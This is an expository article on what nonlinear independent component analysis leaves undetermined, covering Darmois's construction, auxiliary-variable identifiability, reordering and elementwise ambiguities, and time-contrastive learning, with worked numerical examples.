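# What nonlinear independent component analysis leaves undetermined: order, sign and elementwise transformations of the recovered sources

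## Hidden sources, mixtures and what it means to recover them

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical technique for finding hidden variables behind a set of measurements. The user observes only mixtures, assumes that an unknown process produced them from several independent quantities, and tries to undo the mixing. Typical cases in *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) include several people talking at once in front of several microphones, sensors that each record a blend of brain waves, and radio signals that interfere on arrival at a mobile phone. Engineers also call this task blind source separation.

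The sources are n hidden variables s₁, ..., sₙ, which form a vector s. The observation x also has n entries, and x = f(s), where the mixing function f is unknown but smooth and invertible. Independence means that the joint density of the sources is a product, p(s) = p₁(s₁) × ... × pₙ(sₙ), so the value of one source carries no information about the others. Using only the distribution of x, the analyst looks for a function h that undoes f. The outputs h₁(x), ..., hₙ(x) are the recovered coordinates, and the analyst hopes that each of them equals one source.

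Whether the sources can be recovered depends first on the model and only then on the algorithm. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a probabilistic model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same distribution of observations. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings (1, 2) and (2, 4) both give about 69% heads and cannot be distinguished by any number of tosses.

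This definition is too strict for ICA, so a weaker one, *identifiable up to a class*, replaces it. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) defines it by comparing two models that both satisfy the assumptions, one with mixing function f and sources s, the other with f′ and s′. ICA is identifiable up to a class of transformations if, whenever f(s) and f′(s′) have the same distribution, the composite map f′⁻¹∘f belongs to that class. This map mixes the first model's sources into an observation and unmixes it with the second model, which converts the first model's sources into the second's. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee. If the class contained only the identity, any two analysts with unlimited data would recover exactly the same sources, whereas the individual coordinates would have no meaning if the class contained all invertible maps.

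### Linear mixtures

The best understood case is the linear one, x = As, where A is an invertible n by n matrix. Each column of A lists how strongly one source enters each measurement. Take two sources with the values s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, and let the columns of A be (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then x = 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (7, 6). Other matrices, with other source values, give the same observation:

| Change to the model | First column | Second column | First source | Second source | x |
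|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | (7, 6) |
| Double the first source, halve its column | (1, 0.5) | (1, 3) | 6 | 1 | (7, 6) |
| Flip the sign of the second source and of its column | (2, 1) | (−1, −3) | 3 | −1 | (7, 6) |
| Swap the sources and the columns | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | (7, 6) |

The same changes work for every other value of the sources, so all four models fit any data set equally well. If two people are talking in a room, the analyst can recover both voices but not how loudly each person spoke or which voice should be numbered 1. A common convention fixes the scale by giving every source a variance of one, but Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the real variance stays unidentifiable. The convention also leaves the sign undetermined. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes the model with a constant offset, x =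 As + μ. This makes the zero of each source arbitrary too, because adding 5 to a source and subtracting five times its column of A from μ leaves x unchanged.

The standard reference, *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994), shows that linearly mixed sources are identifiable up to order, scale and sign if at most one of them is Gaussian. Forré traces the mathematics behind this result to theorems that Darmois and Skitovich published in 1953 and 1954. The key fact, explained in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), is that two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both of them is Gaussian.

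With two sources and smooth densities one can see why in a few lines. Suppose that two analysts have each found a pair of uncorrelated sources with unit variance. The matrix that converts one pair into the other must then be a rotation through some angle θ, possibly with a reflection. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the densities of s₁ and s₂. The rotated pair (y₁, y₂) has the log density

ℓ₁(y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ) + ℓ₂(−y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

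If y₁ and y₂ are independent, this expression is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, and so its mixed second derivative, once in y₁ and once in y₂, is zero. That derivative works out as

cos θ sin θ × [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)].

It is zero everywhere if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, when the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″(s₁) must equal ℓ₂″(s₂) for every combination of values, which is possible only if both are the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so both sources must be Gaussian, and a single Gaussian source causes no problem.

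Linear ICA cannot distinguish two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance from a rotation of them. Their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. The variables (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are therefore also independent Gaussians with unit variance, although each is an equal blend of both sources. If the sources are instead uniform, the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the new coordinates y₁ and y₂ are dependent, because y₂ must be near zero whenever y₁ is near its largest value. Linear ICA uses this kind of dependence to separate sources, but rotated Gaussian sources have none. Factor analysis, an older method that assumes Gaussian factors, has had the same problem for decades, under the name "factor rotation".

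### Why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear

Finding independent outputs is equivalent to finding the sources in the linear, non-Gaussian case, but not for a general invertible f. One mild ambiguity arises because any function of s₁ alone is independent of any function of s₂ alone, as *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear BSS* (2007) notes. The analyst might therefore recover s₁³ and the exponential of s₂ instead of s₁ and s₂. A more serious problem is that functions that mix the sources can also be independent.

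The French statistician Georges Darmois gave a recipe for producing such functions in the early 1950s. In two dimensions it runs as follows. Keep x₁ as the first output. For the second, replace x₂ by its conditional distribution function given x₁,

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

where capitals stand for the random quantities and small letters for the values observed. This is the rank of x₂, as a fraction between 0 and 1, among all the observations that share the same x₁. Whatever x₁ happens to be, such a fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Hence z₂ is independent of x₁. The recipe needs only a continuous distribution for x, and the true mixing function appears nowhere in it.

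For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent waiting times, each with the exponential density e^(−s), and let the measurements be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The density of x is e^(−x₁) for 0 < x₂ < x₁. This formula does not contain x₂, so for a fixed x₁, x₂ is uniform between 0 and x₁, and Darmois's fraction is z₂ = x₂/x₁ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂). The two outputs are the total waiting time and the second source's share of it. They are exactly independent, yet each depends on both sources. The mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, so linear ICA would have recovered s₁ and s₂. The total and the share are alternative solutions only because nonlinear functions are allowed.

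Although the total is not exponential, we cannot reject the rivals for having the wrong distributions, because a function of one variable can give a continuous variable any distribution. Let t be the total. Then t − ln(1 + t) and −ln(1 − z₂) are independent exponential variables with mean 1, just like the true sources, and an invertible function maps them to the same x. If the true sources are (1, 3), the false ones are about (2.39, 1.39); if the true ones are (3, 1), the false ones are about (2.39, 0.29). The first false source has the same value in both cases. Identifiability in the sense defined above fails completely, because the two models have identical source distributions and identical data, yet the map between their sources mixes them. The example also shows why non-Gaussianity, which made the sources identifiable in the linear case, does not help here.

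The recipe can also start from other functions of the measurements besides x₁. One first applies a smooth transformation that makes the chosen function the first coordinate, so almost any function of the data can pass for an independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, extended the argument to n dimensions. Their construction replaces each measurement in turn by its conditional distribution function given the earlier ones, which turns the data into n independent uniform variables. They showed that if the mixing function may be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they built parameterized families of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that reordering the measurements before the construction gives a different solution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent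 component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, point out that one can also reshape the uniform outputs into Gaussian ones and rotate them through any angle. They also draw the absurd conclusion that x₁ itself would always count as a source, which in the room with two speakers would mean treating the raw recording from the first microphone as a voice.

The result matters outside signal processing because much work on "disentanglement", the attempt to make a neural network isolate the factors behind images or other data, relied on little more than independence. The variational autoencoder, a network that encodes data in a few hidden variables and reconstructs the data from them, usually assumes that these variables are independent and Gaussian, so it has the rotation problem as well as Darmois's. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite a large experimental comparison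 in which such models gave substantially different results depending on their settings and the random seed, as one would expect from non-uniqueness alone.

### Auxiliary variables

The construction treats every observation as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Real data often have more structure, and one can use it to avoid the 1999 result without restricting f. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) put this approach into a general form. It uses an auxiliary variable u, which the analyst observes together with x. The sources are independent given u, so that p(s | u) = p₁(s₁ | u) × ... × pₙ(sₙ | u), and their distributions change with u, while the mixing function stays the same. The auxiliary variable may be a time segment, the previous value of a time series, a class label, the patient in a medical study or the country in an international survey.

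For example, two microphones in a street might pick up traffic and birdsong while a recorder stamps each sample with the hour. Traffic is heavy at eight in the morning and light at four, and birds are loudest around dawn. We assume that within any one hour the two sound levels are independent. The hour is the auxiliary variable, and nobody has to know how loud the traffic or the birds actually were.

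The gain is that the recovered coordinates now have to be independent at every value of u. Go back to the total and the share, and suppose that for a second value of u the mean of s₂ drops from 1 to 1/2 while s₁ keeps its mean of 1. The density of the sources becomes 2e^(−s₁ − 2s₂). In terms of the total t and the share z₂ it is

2t × e^(−t) × e^(−t z₂),

and the last factor does not split into a function of t times a function of z₂. Large totals now go with small shares for the second source, and an analyst who compared the two values of u would reject this rival at once. If both means had dropped to 1/2 together, however, the density would be 4t × e^(−2t), which does split, and the rival would survive. So it is not enough that the distributions change. They must change in enough different ways, and the identifiability theorems make this precise in what the literature calls a variability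 assumption.

Even when that assumption holds, nonlinear ICA recovers less than linear ICA does. If s₁ and s₂ are independent at every value of u, so are s₁³ and the exponential of s₂, so the order of the sources and a separate invertible function of each one remain undetermined. Researchers usually test a method on simulated data, where they know the true sources, and report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the average absolute correlation between true sources and recovered coordinates, paired one-to-one to make that average as large as possible.

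## Why reordering and elementwise transformation always remain

If the mixing function and the source distributions are unrestricted, no algorithm can determine the order of the sources or rule out a separate invertible transformation of each one. A matching change to the mixing function compensates for any such change to the sources, so the data stay the same.

Let h(s) = (h₁(s₁), ..., hₙ(sₙ)) apply an invertible function to each source, let P be a reordering, and define new sources and a new mixing function by

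s′ = P h(s) and f′ = f ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ P⁻¹.

The new mixing function undoes the reordering, undoes the functions hᵢ and then applies the old mixing, so that

f′(s′) = f(h⁻¹(P⁻¹(P h(s)))) = f(s) = x.

The two models agree on every observation, which is stronger than agreeing in distribution. The auxiliary variable u is unchanged, so the pair (x, u) has the same joint distribution in both. The new model also satisfies the assumptions. Each new source is a function of exactly one old source, so the new sources are still independent given u. If each hᵢ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, f′ is smooth and invertible because f is.

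In the example of the two waiting times s₁ and s₂, the measurements are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Squaring the second source, taking the logarithm of the first and swapping them gives s′ = (s₂², ln s₁), with the new mixing function f′(a, b) = (e^b + √a, √a). If the original sources are (1, 3), the observation is (4, 3). The new sources are then (9, 0), and f′ also maps them to (1 + 3, 3) = (4, 3). If s₁ has a mean of 1 at one value of the auxiliary variable u and a mean of 2 at another, its distribution stretches by a factor of two between these values, whereas the distribution of ln s₁ keeps its shape and moves up by ln 2, or about 0.69. An analyst who recovered s₁ would therefore report that u stretches the source, and one who recovered ln s₁ would report that u shifts it, though both models would fit the data perfectly.

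Even with unlimited data, any method's input is only the distribution of (x, u). This distribution is the same whether the true sources are s or s′, so the method gives the same output in both cases and cannot recover the true sources in both. A method might give a single answer by returning the smoothest mixing function that fits, but this answer is right only under the extra assumption that the true mixing function f is the smoothest one.

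In *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures*, Taleb and Jutten (1999) proved that, in general, nonlinearly mixed sources cannot be separated without nonlinear distortion, so they studied a restricted kind of mixture. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* treats two models as equivalent if they differ only by the substitution above, for some P and h, and calls this the strongest identifiability feasible without further parametric assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes the remaining freedom as trivial compared with the non-uniqueness that Darmois's recipe exposes, and as analogous to rescaling and reordering in linear ICA.

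The analogy is exact as far as the mechanism goes. Forré writes the linear ambiguity as a single identity,

As + μ = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹(s − c)) + (Ac + μ),

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of scale factors and c a vector of shifts. This is the same substitution with a straight line for each hᵢ. "Trivial" is more doubtful. A straight line has two unknown numbers, but an arbitrary invertible function has no such short description, and much of what one would like to say about a source depends on it.

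Requiring smoothness narrows the choice of h a little. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019; the published version of the 2018 paper on auxiliary variables) requires f and its inverse to have continuous second derivatives. Cubing a waiting time is still allowed, because a waiting time is positive. But if a source can be zero, the cube root has an infinite slope there, so f′ would not be smooth. The function s + s³ avoids this problem, as do countless others.

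### More values of the auxiliary variable do not help

A second value of u was enough to rule out the total and the share as sources, but no number of additional values can rule out the logarithm of s₁. The substitution uses the same h and the same P at every value of u, and it preserves independence at each one.

A subtler hope concerns the variability assumption. If only the true sources satisfied it, the assumption would itself pick out the right scale for each source. To see that this fails, we need its exact form. Write qᵢ(sᵢ, u) for the logarithm of pᵢ(sᵢ | u), and collect the first and second derivatives with respect to the sources in a vector with 2n entries,

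w(s, u) = (q₁′, ..., qₙ′, q₁″, ..., qₙ″).

Hyvärinen and colleagues require that for every point s there are 2n + 1 values u₀, u₁, ..., u₂ₙ for which the 2n difference vectors w(s, uⱼ) − w(s, u₀) are linearly independent. With two sources, u must therefore take at least five values.

Now describe source i by tᵢ = hᵢ(sᵢ) instead, and let gᵢ be the inverse of hᵢ, so that sᵢ = gᵢ(tᵢ). By the change-of-variables formula the log density of tᵢ is

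qᵢ(gᵢ(tᵢ), u) + log |gᵢ′(tᵢ)|.

The added term depends on the new scale but not on u, so it cancels when we subtract the log density at u₀ from the log density at uⱼ. Let dᵢ be this difference as a function of sᵢ. As a function of tᵢ it is simply dᵢ(gᵢ(tᵢ)), and the chain rule gives its derivatives:

first derivative: gᵢ′ dᵢ′

second derivative: gᵢ″ dᵢ′ + (gᵢ′)² dᵢ″

So the new pair of derivatives is the old pair (dᵢ′, dᵢ″) multiplied by a triangular matrix with the rows (gᵢ′, 0) and (gᵢ″, (gᵢ′)²). Its determinant is (gᵢ′)³, which is never zero, because both gᵢ and its inverse are smooth. For all n sources together we get a triangular matrix of size 2n by 2n, whose determinant is the product of the n cubes. It does not contain u, so one and the same invertible matrix multiplies all 2n difference vectors. Multiplying by an invertible matrix cannot make independent vectors dependent or dependent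 vectors independent. Reordering the sources only reorders the entries. The variability assumption therefore holds for both models or for neither. (The functions gᵢ need three derivatives here, so that log |gᵢ′| has two.)

A single source with three values of u illustrates the calculation. At u₀ the source is a waiting time with mean 1, at u₁ it is the sum of two such waiting times, and at u₂ it is a waiting time with mean 1/2.

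| Value of u | Density of s | Log density minus that at u₀ | Its two derivatives in s | Its two derivatives in t = ln s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | e^(−s) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| u₁ | s e^(−s) | ln s | (1/s, −1/s²) | (1, 0) |
| u₂ | 2e^(−2s) | ln 2 − s | (−1, 0) | (−s, −s) |

On either scale the vectors for u₁ and u₂ point in different directions, so the assumption holds. If the source at u₁ were instead a single waiting time with mean 1/3, the vectors in s would be (−2, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie on one line, so the assumption would fail. Taking the logarithm of the source changes the vectors to (−2s, −2s) and (−s, −s). The second derivatives are no longer zero, but the vectors still lie on one line and the assumption still fails.

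### The intersection theorem

The absorption argument is one case of a general result about models with hidden variables. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe such a model by the set of mixing functions, which they call generators, and the set of source distributions that it allows. Any generator may be paired with any distribution. The generators must be one-to-one and all have the same range. An indeterminacy transformation is a map A of the source space that takes one such pair to another with the same data distribution, where the generators satisfy f_b = f_a ∘ A⁻¹ except on a set of probability zero.

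The theorem is that the indeterminacy transformations of the model are exactly the maps that meet two conditions. The map must have the form f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, where f_a and f_b are allowed generators, and it must carry some allowed source distribution to an allowed source distribution.

To prove this, suppose that generator f_a with source distribution P_a gives the same data distribution as f_b with P_b. The map f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a belongs to the first collection by definition. It also belongs to the second, because f_a turns sources with distribution P_a into observations with the common data distribution, and f_b⁻¹ turns those observations into sources with distribution P_b. Conversely, suppose that a map A is in both collections, so that A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a for some pair of generators and A carries some P_a to some P_b. If s has distribution P_a, then A(s) has distribution P_b, and f_b(A(s)) = f_a(s).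 The model with f_b and P_b therefore produces the same data distribution as the model with f_a and P_a, and A converts the sources of the second model into those of the first.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if the intersection contains only the identity, again ignoring sets of probability zero. If the intersection contains other maps, the model is weakly identifiable up to those maps. Weak identifiability may still be enough for a task if none of these maps changes the task's answer.

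Factor analysis and linear ICA are a good first test because they use the same generators but leave different things undetermined. In both, the first collection consists of the invertible matrices. Factor analysis allows only one source distribution, the standard Gaussian, so the second collection contains only the maps that leave this distribution unchanged. The matrices among them are the rotations and reflections. Doubling a factor is ruled out because it would give the factor a variance of 4, and the model requires a variance of 1. Linear ICA allows any independent sources as long as at most one is Gaussian. Doubling a source gives another allowed distribution, so the scale is undetermined. Rotations are ruled out, except those that only swap sources or flip signs, because by Comon's theorem all others would make the sources dependent. The scale ambiguity of ICA therefore comes from leaving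 the source distributions open, and fixing them in advance is one way to shrink the class of indeterminacies.

For the model with an auxiliary variable u, Xi and Bloem-Reddy treat each value of u as a known environment with its own set of allowed distributions and a generator that all environments share. An indeterminacy transformation must then belong to the second collection of every environment. Adding an environment therefore cannot enlarge the set of indeterminacies, but it need not shrink the set, although Xi and Bloem-Reddy conclude that it does. If every environment allows all products of independent distributions, the collections are identical, so intersecting them removes nothing. The map from the two waiting times to the total and the share is in all of them, because the sources might have the same distribution in every environment. Excluding this map requires a condition on the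 environments jointly, such as the variability assumption.

The theorem covers this joint condition if we treat the pair (s, u) as the hidden vector and let the generator copy u to the output, so that it maps (s, u) to (f(s), u). The allowed distributions are the joint distributions of s and u for which the sources are independent given u and the variability assumption holds. By the theorem, the indeterminacy transformations are exactly the smooth invertible maps of s, the same for all u, that carry one such joint distribution to another. The calculations above show that reorderings and smooth elementwise maps do this. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that no other map does, using an argument tied to their learning method, which we discuss with that method.

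### Order, orientation and an increasing function

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* writes each remaining transformation as an increasing function of each source, followed by a signed permutation, which reorders the results and may flip the sign of any of them. This split is unique. The order is determined by which source each recovered coordinate depends on, and the sign by whether the coordinate rises or falls as that source rises. Undoing both leaves a single increasing function per source.

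For n sources, there are n! orders and 2ⁿ combinations of orientations, which gives 8 possibilities for two sources, 3,840 for five and about 3.7 billion for ten. The number is always finite, and some outside knowledge about each source would identify the right possibility. In the street example, a person who listens to the recovered coordinates can tell the traffic from the birds, and can fix the orientations by knowing one loud and one quiet moment for each.

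No finite number of direct measurements can fully determine the increasing functions. In linear ICA with an offset, the true source is a straight-line function of the recovered coordinate, so measuring the source at two different values would fix the line's offset and slope, including the slope's sign. In the nonlinear case, measuring the source at ten moments would fix the function at ten points. Between neighbouring points, the function could still be any smooth increasing curve that joins them, and beyond the outermost points it could continue as any smooth increasing curve. A hundred measurements would narrow the gaps but leave infinitely many possible curves in each. Mathematicians call such a family of functions infinite-dimensional because no finite list of numbers is enough to specify one member.

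The class is also a group, which means that composing two members or inverting one gives another member. So if two analysts each recover the sources up to a transformation in this class, their results also differ from each other by such a transformation. Neither can show from the data that only the other's coordinates are distorted.

### Continuity and gaps in the support

Each recovered coordinate always increases or always decreases with its source only because of two further assumptions. The first is that the mixing function and its inverse are smooth, which makes the map between two models' sources continuous. The second is that each source's values fill an interval, finite or infinite. A continuous invertible function on an interval must rise throughout or fall throughout, because if it rose and then fell it would take some value twice. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time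 and Continuous-Time Signals* can therefore describe recovery up to a permutation and a "monotone scaling" of each signal. Continuity also keeps the order fixed. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if a recovered coordinate depended on s₁ in one region and s₂ in the next, the matrix of derivatives would have to become singular somewhere in between, which a smooth inverse rules out.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* assumes a connected support, which means that the possible source values form one piece. Suppose instead that one source is the temperature of a furnace that is always either cold, between 10 and 30 degrees, or hot, between 800 and 900. Define h(s) = 40 − s for a cold furnace and h(s) = s for a hot one. This function is invertible and continuous at every temperature that occurs. If the mixing function only has to be smooth and invertible at values that occur,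 we can replace s with h(s) and change the mixing function to undo h, which leaves the observations the same. The recovered coordinate then falls with temperature while the furnace is cold and rises with temperature while it is hot. The data can't rule this out, because the furnace is never at a temperature between the two ranges.

A stricter model could require f to be smooth and invertible for all real values, including temperatures that never occur. The determinant of the derivative matrix of the map between the two models would then never be zero, so its sign would be the same everywhere. This rules out reversing only the cold range, which would make the sign negative there and positive in the hot range. The two ranges can still trade places. If there is one other source, with values in a bounded interval, the cold and hot states fill two separate rectangles in the plane of the two sources.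 A smooth invertible map of the plane can slide the cold rectangle around the hot one to its other side. This adds 1,000 to every cold temperature and leaves the hot ones unchanged. The recovered coordinate still rises with temperature within each range, but a cold furnace has a higher value than a hot one. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* compares models only on the support, because data cannot identify a mixing function beyond it.

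Without continuity, the order of a source's values can be lost even when its support has no gaps. The theorem of Xi and Bloem-Reddy assumes only that the functions are measurable, which is true of almost any function one can write down. Suppose a source is uniform between 0 and 1, and we swap the first two decimal digits of each value. Then 0.37 becomes 0.73 and 0.41 becomes 0.14, so the larger of the two is now the smaller. The swap cuts the interval into a hundred slices and rearranges them. The swapped source is still uniform and independent of the other sources, and swapping again recovers the original. If the model allows every invertible measurable mixing function, this rearrangement is as legitimate as doubling the source. Independence alone therefore does not guarantee that a recovered coordinate keeps or reverses the order of a source's values. That guarantee also depends on continuous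 mixing and a support without gaps.

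## Learning sources by classifying time segments

Time-contrastive learning (TCL) recovers sources by training a neural network to estimate which part of a recording an observation comes from. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced the method for sources whose distributions change over time. Hyvärinen and Morioka presented their theory as the first rigorous and general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues later wrote that the first proof was probably the one for a 2014 method by Sprekeler and colleagues, which requires sources with different autocorrelations.

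The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the time series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every observation with the number of its segment.
3. Train a network to predict the label from the observation alone. The last hidden layer computes n features, h(x) = (h₁(x), ..., hₙ(x)). The output layer gives segment k the score vₖ · h(x) + bₖ, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.
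4. Discard the output layer and apply linear ICA to the features.

In the street example, each hour could be a segment. The network would take the two microphone readings from a single instant and return a probability for each hour. A loud rumble is more likely at eight in the morning than at four, but it can occur at either time, so even the best network would often choose the wrong hour. These errors don't matter, because TCL needs accurate probabilities rather than correct guesses.

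### Why the features contain the sources

The output layer turns the scores into probabilities by multinomial logistic regression: the probability of segment k is proportional to exp(vₖ · h(x) + bₖ). Only differences between scores matter, so we can set v₁ and b₁ to zero. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of segment k is proportional to πₖ pₖ(x), where πₖ is the fraction of observations in segment k and pₖ is their density there. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two sets of probabilities agree. Dividing the probability of segment k by that of segment 1 and taking the logarithm gives

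vₖ · h(x) + bₖ = log pₖ(x) − log p₁(x) + log(πₖ/π₁).

If the segments have equal length, the last term is zero and the score is a difference of log densities. For example, if an observation's density is three times as high in segment 5 as in segment 1, its score for segment 5 is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Nothing so far involves sources. Hyvärinen and Morioka now assume that the sources are independent within each segment and that source i has the log density

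λᵢ(k) q(sᵢ) − log Z(λᵢ(k)).

Here q is a fixed function, the same for all sources in the simplest version, λᵢ(k) is a number that varies by segment, and Z makes the density integrate to one. These densities form an exponential family with sufficient statistic q. Setting q(s) = −s²/2 gives a Gaussian source whose variance changes between segments. Setting q(s) = −|s| gives a Laplacian source with average magnitude 1/λ, whose density (λ/2)e^(−λ|s|) has a sharp peak at zero.

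To get the density of x, we add the log densities of the sources and a term for the way the mixing stretches space, log |det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse mixing function. The mixing function is the same in every segment, so this term cancels from log pₖ(x) − log p₁(x), which leaves

[λ₁(k) − λ₁(1)] q(s₁) + ... + [λₙ(k) − λₙ(1)] q(sₙ) = vₖ · h(x) + cₖ,

where cₖ collects everything that does not depend on x. There is one such equation for each segment. Put the differences λᵢ(k) − λᵢ(1) into a matrix L with one row per segment and one column per source. If L has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others, we can solve the equations for the sources:

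q(s) = B h(x) + d,

where q(s) stands for the vector (q(s₁), ..., q(sₙ)), B is a constant matrix and d a constant vector. The matrix B must be invertible. Otherwise some weighted sum of the q(sᵢ) would be constant, which is impossible because each depends on a different source. This is the paper's main theorem.

Two Laplacian sources and four segments show what the rank condition requires. Write m₁ = |s₁| and m₂ = |s₂| for their magnitudes.

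| Segment | λ₁ | λ₂ | Log density minus that in segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | ln 2 − m₁ |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | ln 3 − 2m₂ |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | ln 6 − m₁ − 2m₂ |

The scores for segments 2 and 3 determine m₁ and m₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ were equal in every segment, each score would depend only on the sum m₁ + m₂. A network could then classify as well as possible by computing just this sum, so training would not require it to separate the sources. The condition still allows many segments to share a distribution, as Hyvärinen and Morioka note, since L usually has far more rows than columns. If a source keeps the same distribution throughout, its column in L is zero and the features carry no information about it. One can therefore reduce the number of dimensions by giving the network only as many features as there are changing sources.

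The classifier cannot determine B, because the features m₁ + m₂ and m₁ − m₂ would give the same scores as m₁ and m₂ if the output layer had different weights. The fourth step therefore applies linear ICA, which requires non-Gaussian inputs. The q(sᵢ) are non-Gaussian because q has an upper limit, unlike a Gaussian variable. Linear ICA also requires the q(sᵢ) to be independent over the whole recording, not just within each segment. In the first three segments of the table, source 1 is quiet only while source 2 is loud, so their magnitudes are negatively correlated across those segments. Adding the fourth segment removes the correlation, because each level of source 1 then occurs equally often with each level of source 2. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore assume that the λᵢ(k) vary randomly and independently for each source. Traffic and birdsong that both peak in the morning would violate this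 assumption.

Even when every assumption holds, the scale on which a source is measured remains unknown. Hyvärinen and Morioka allow each source a baseline, an additional term in its log density that is the same in every segment and so cancels as the stretching term does. Describing a Laplacian source by t = s + s³ instead of s changes only this baseline and leaves the value of q(s) for each observation unchanged. TCL with linear ICA thus determines q(sᵢ) up to order, a scale factor and an offset, but not whether s or t is the real source.

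### Lost signs and reversed directions

For Laplacian and Gaussian sources, q(s) is the same for s and −s, so the output of linear ICA is a magnitude and doesn't show whether the source was positive or negative at any given moment. Losing the sign of every sample separately loses much more information than the unknown orientation that every nonlinear ICA method leaves, which is a single choice between two possibilities for a whole source.

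The second corollary in the paper shows how to recover the missing signs if q is a strictly monotonic function of |s|. Then q(sᵢ) reaches its maximum exactly where sᵢ = 0. The observations with sᵢ = 0 form a surface in data space, which separates positive from negative values of sᵢ because the mixing is invertible and continuous. One can therefore give the magnitudes on one side of the surface a plus sign and those on the other a minus sign. The data do not determine which side should be positive, so each source is recovered only up to a flip of its overall sign and an increasing transformation.

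For example, let the mixing be x₁ = s₁ + s₂² and x₂ = s₂, so that s₁ = x₁ − x₂². The observations with s₁ = 0 form the parabola x₁ = x₂². Suppose the first source has the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 at four moments, and we have scaled the output of linear ICA to equal the source's magnitude.

| s₁ | s₂ | Observation x | Magnitude of s₁ | Side of the parabola | Signed result | Equally valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
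| −2 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | left | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | left | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | right | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | right | 2 | −2 |

The magnitudes 2, 1, 1, 2 allow 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns, and the parabola reduces these to two. One puts the four moments in the correct order and the other puts them in exactly the reverse order. The magnitudes alone give neither order, and their correlation with s₁ over these four moments is zero. One has to find the surface because x₁ alone does not determine the sign of the source. The second and fourth observations have the same x₁, but the source is negative in one and positive in the other.

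Hyvärinen and Morioka remark that this construction "may be very difficult to implement in practice". With 20 sources, the surface for each source has 19 dimensions, and practically no observation lies exactly on it. One would have to locate the surface from small estimated magnitudes, and an error in its location would give the wrong sign to every observation between the true surface and the estimated one. The construction is unnecessary if q takes a different value at each possible value of a source. For example, an exponentially distributed waiting time is always positive and has q(s) = −s, so the method loses no signs.

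### The experiments of 2016

Hyvärinen and Morioka simulated 20 Laplacian sources in segments of 512 points, drawing each source's standard deviation at random between 0 and 1 for every segment. They mixed the sources with an invertible neural network that had random weights and one to five layers. The number of segments ranged from 8 to 512, so the largest data set had 262,144 points. After applying TCL and linear ICA, they computed the MCC between the recovered coordinates and the true |sᵢ|, without trying to restore the signs.

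The paper compares TCL with three other methods, taking absolute values of those methods' outputs to make the comparison fair. The first is a linear ICA method that uses changes in variance. The second is kTDSEP, a nonlinear method based on correlations over time; only the 20 components that best matched the true sources were kept. The third is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs. The linear method did very well when the mixing had one layer and was therefore linear. With two or more layers, TCL had higher correlations than all the others. The correlations, which the paper plots as curves without a table of values, rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers.

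Hyvärinen and Morioka attribute the gain from more segments to the larger amount of data, but the rank condition must also contribute. The first row of L is always zero, so 20 sources require at least 21 segments, and the runs with 8 and 16 segments could not satisfy the theorem however long the segments were. The simulation also favoured TCL because the network used the true segment boundaries, had as many layers as the mixing, and ended in units that output absolute values, which matches the Laplacian q. It confirms that the method can work when the user knows these details.

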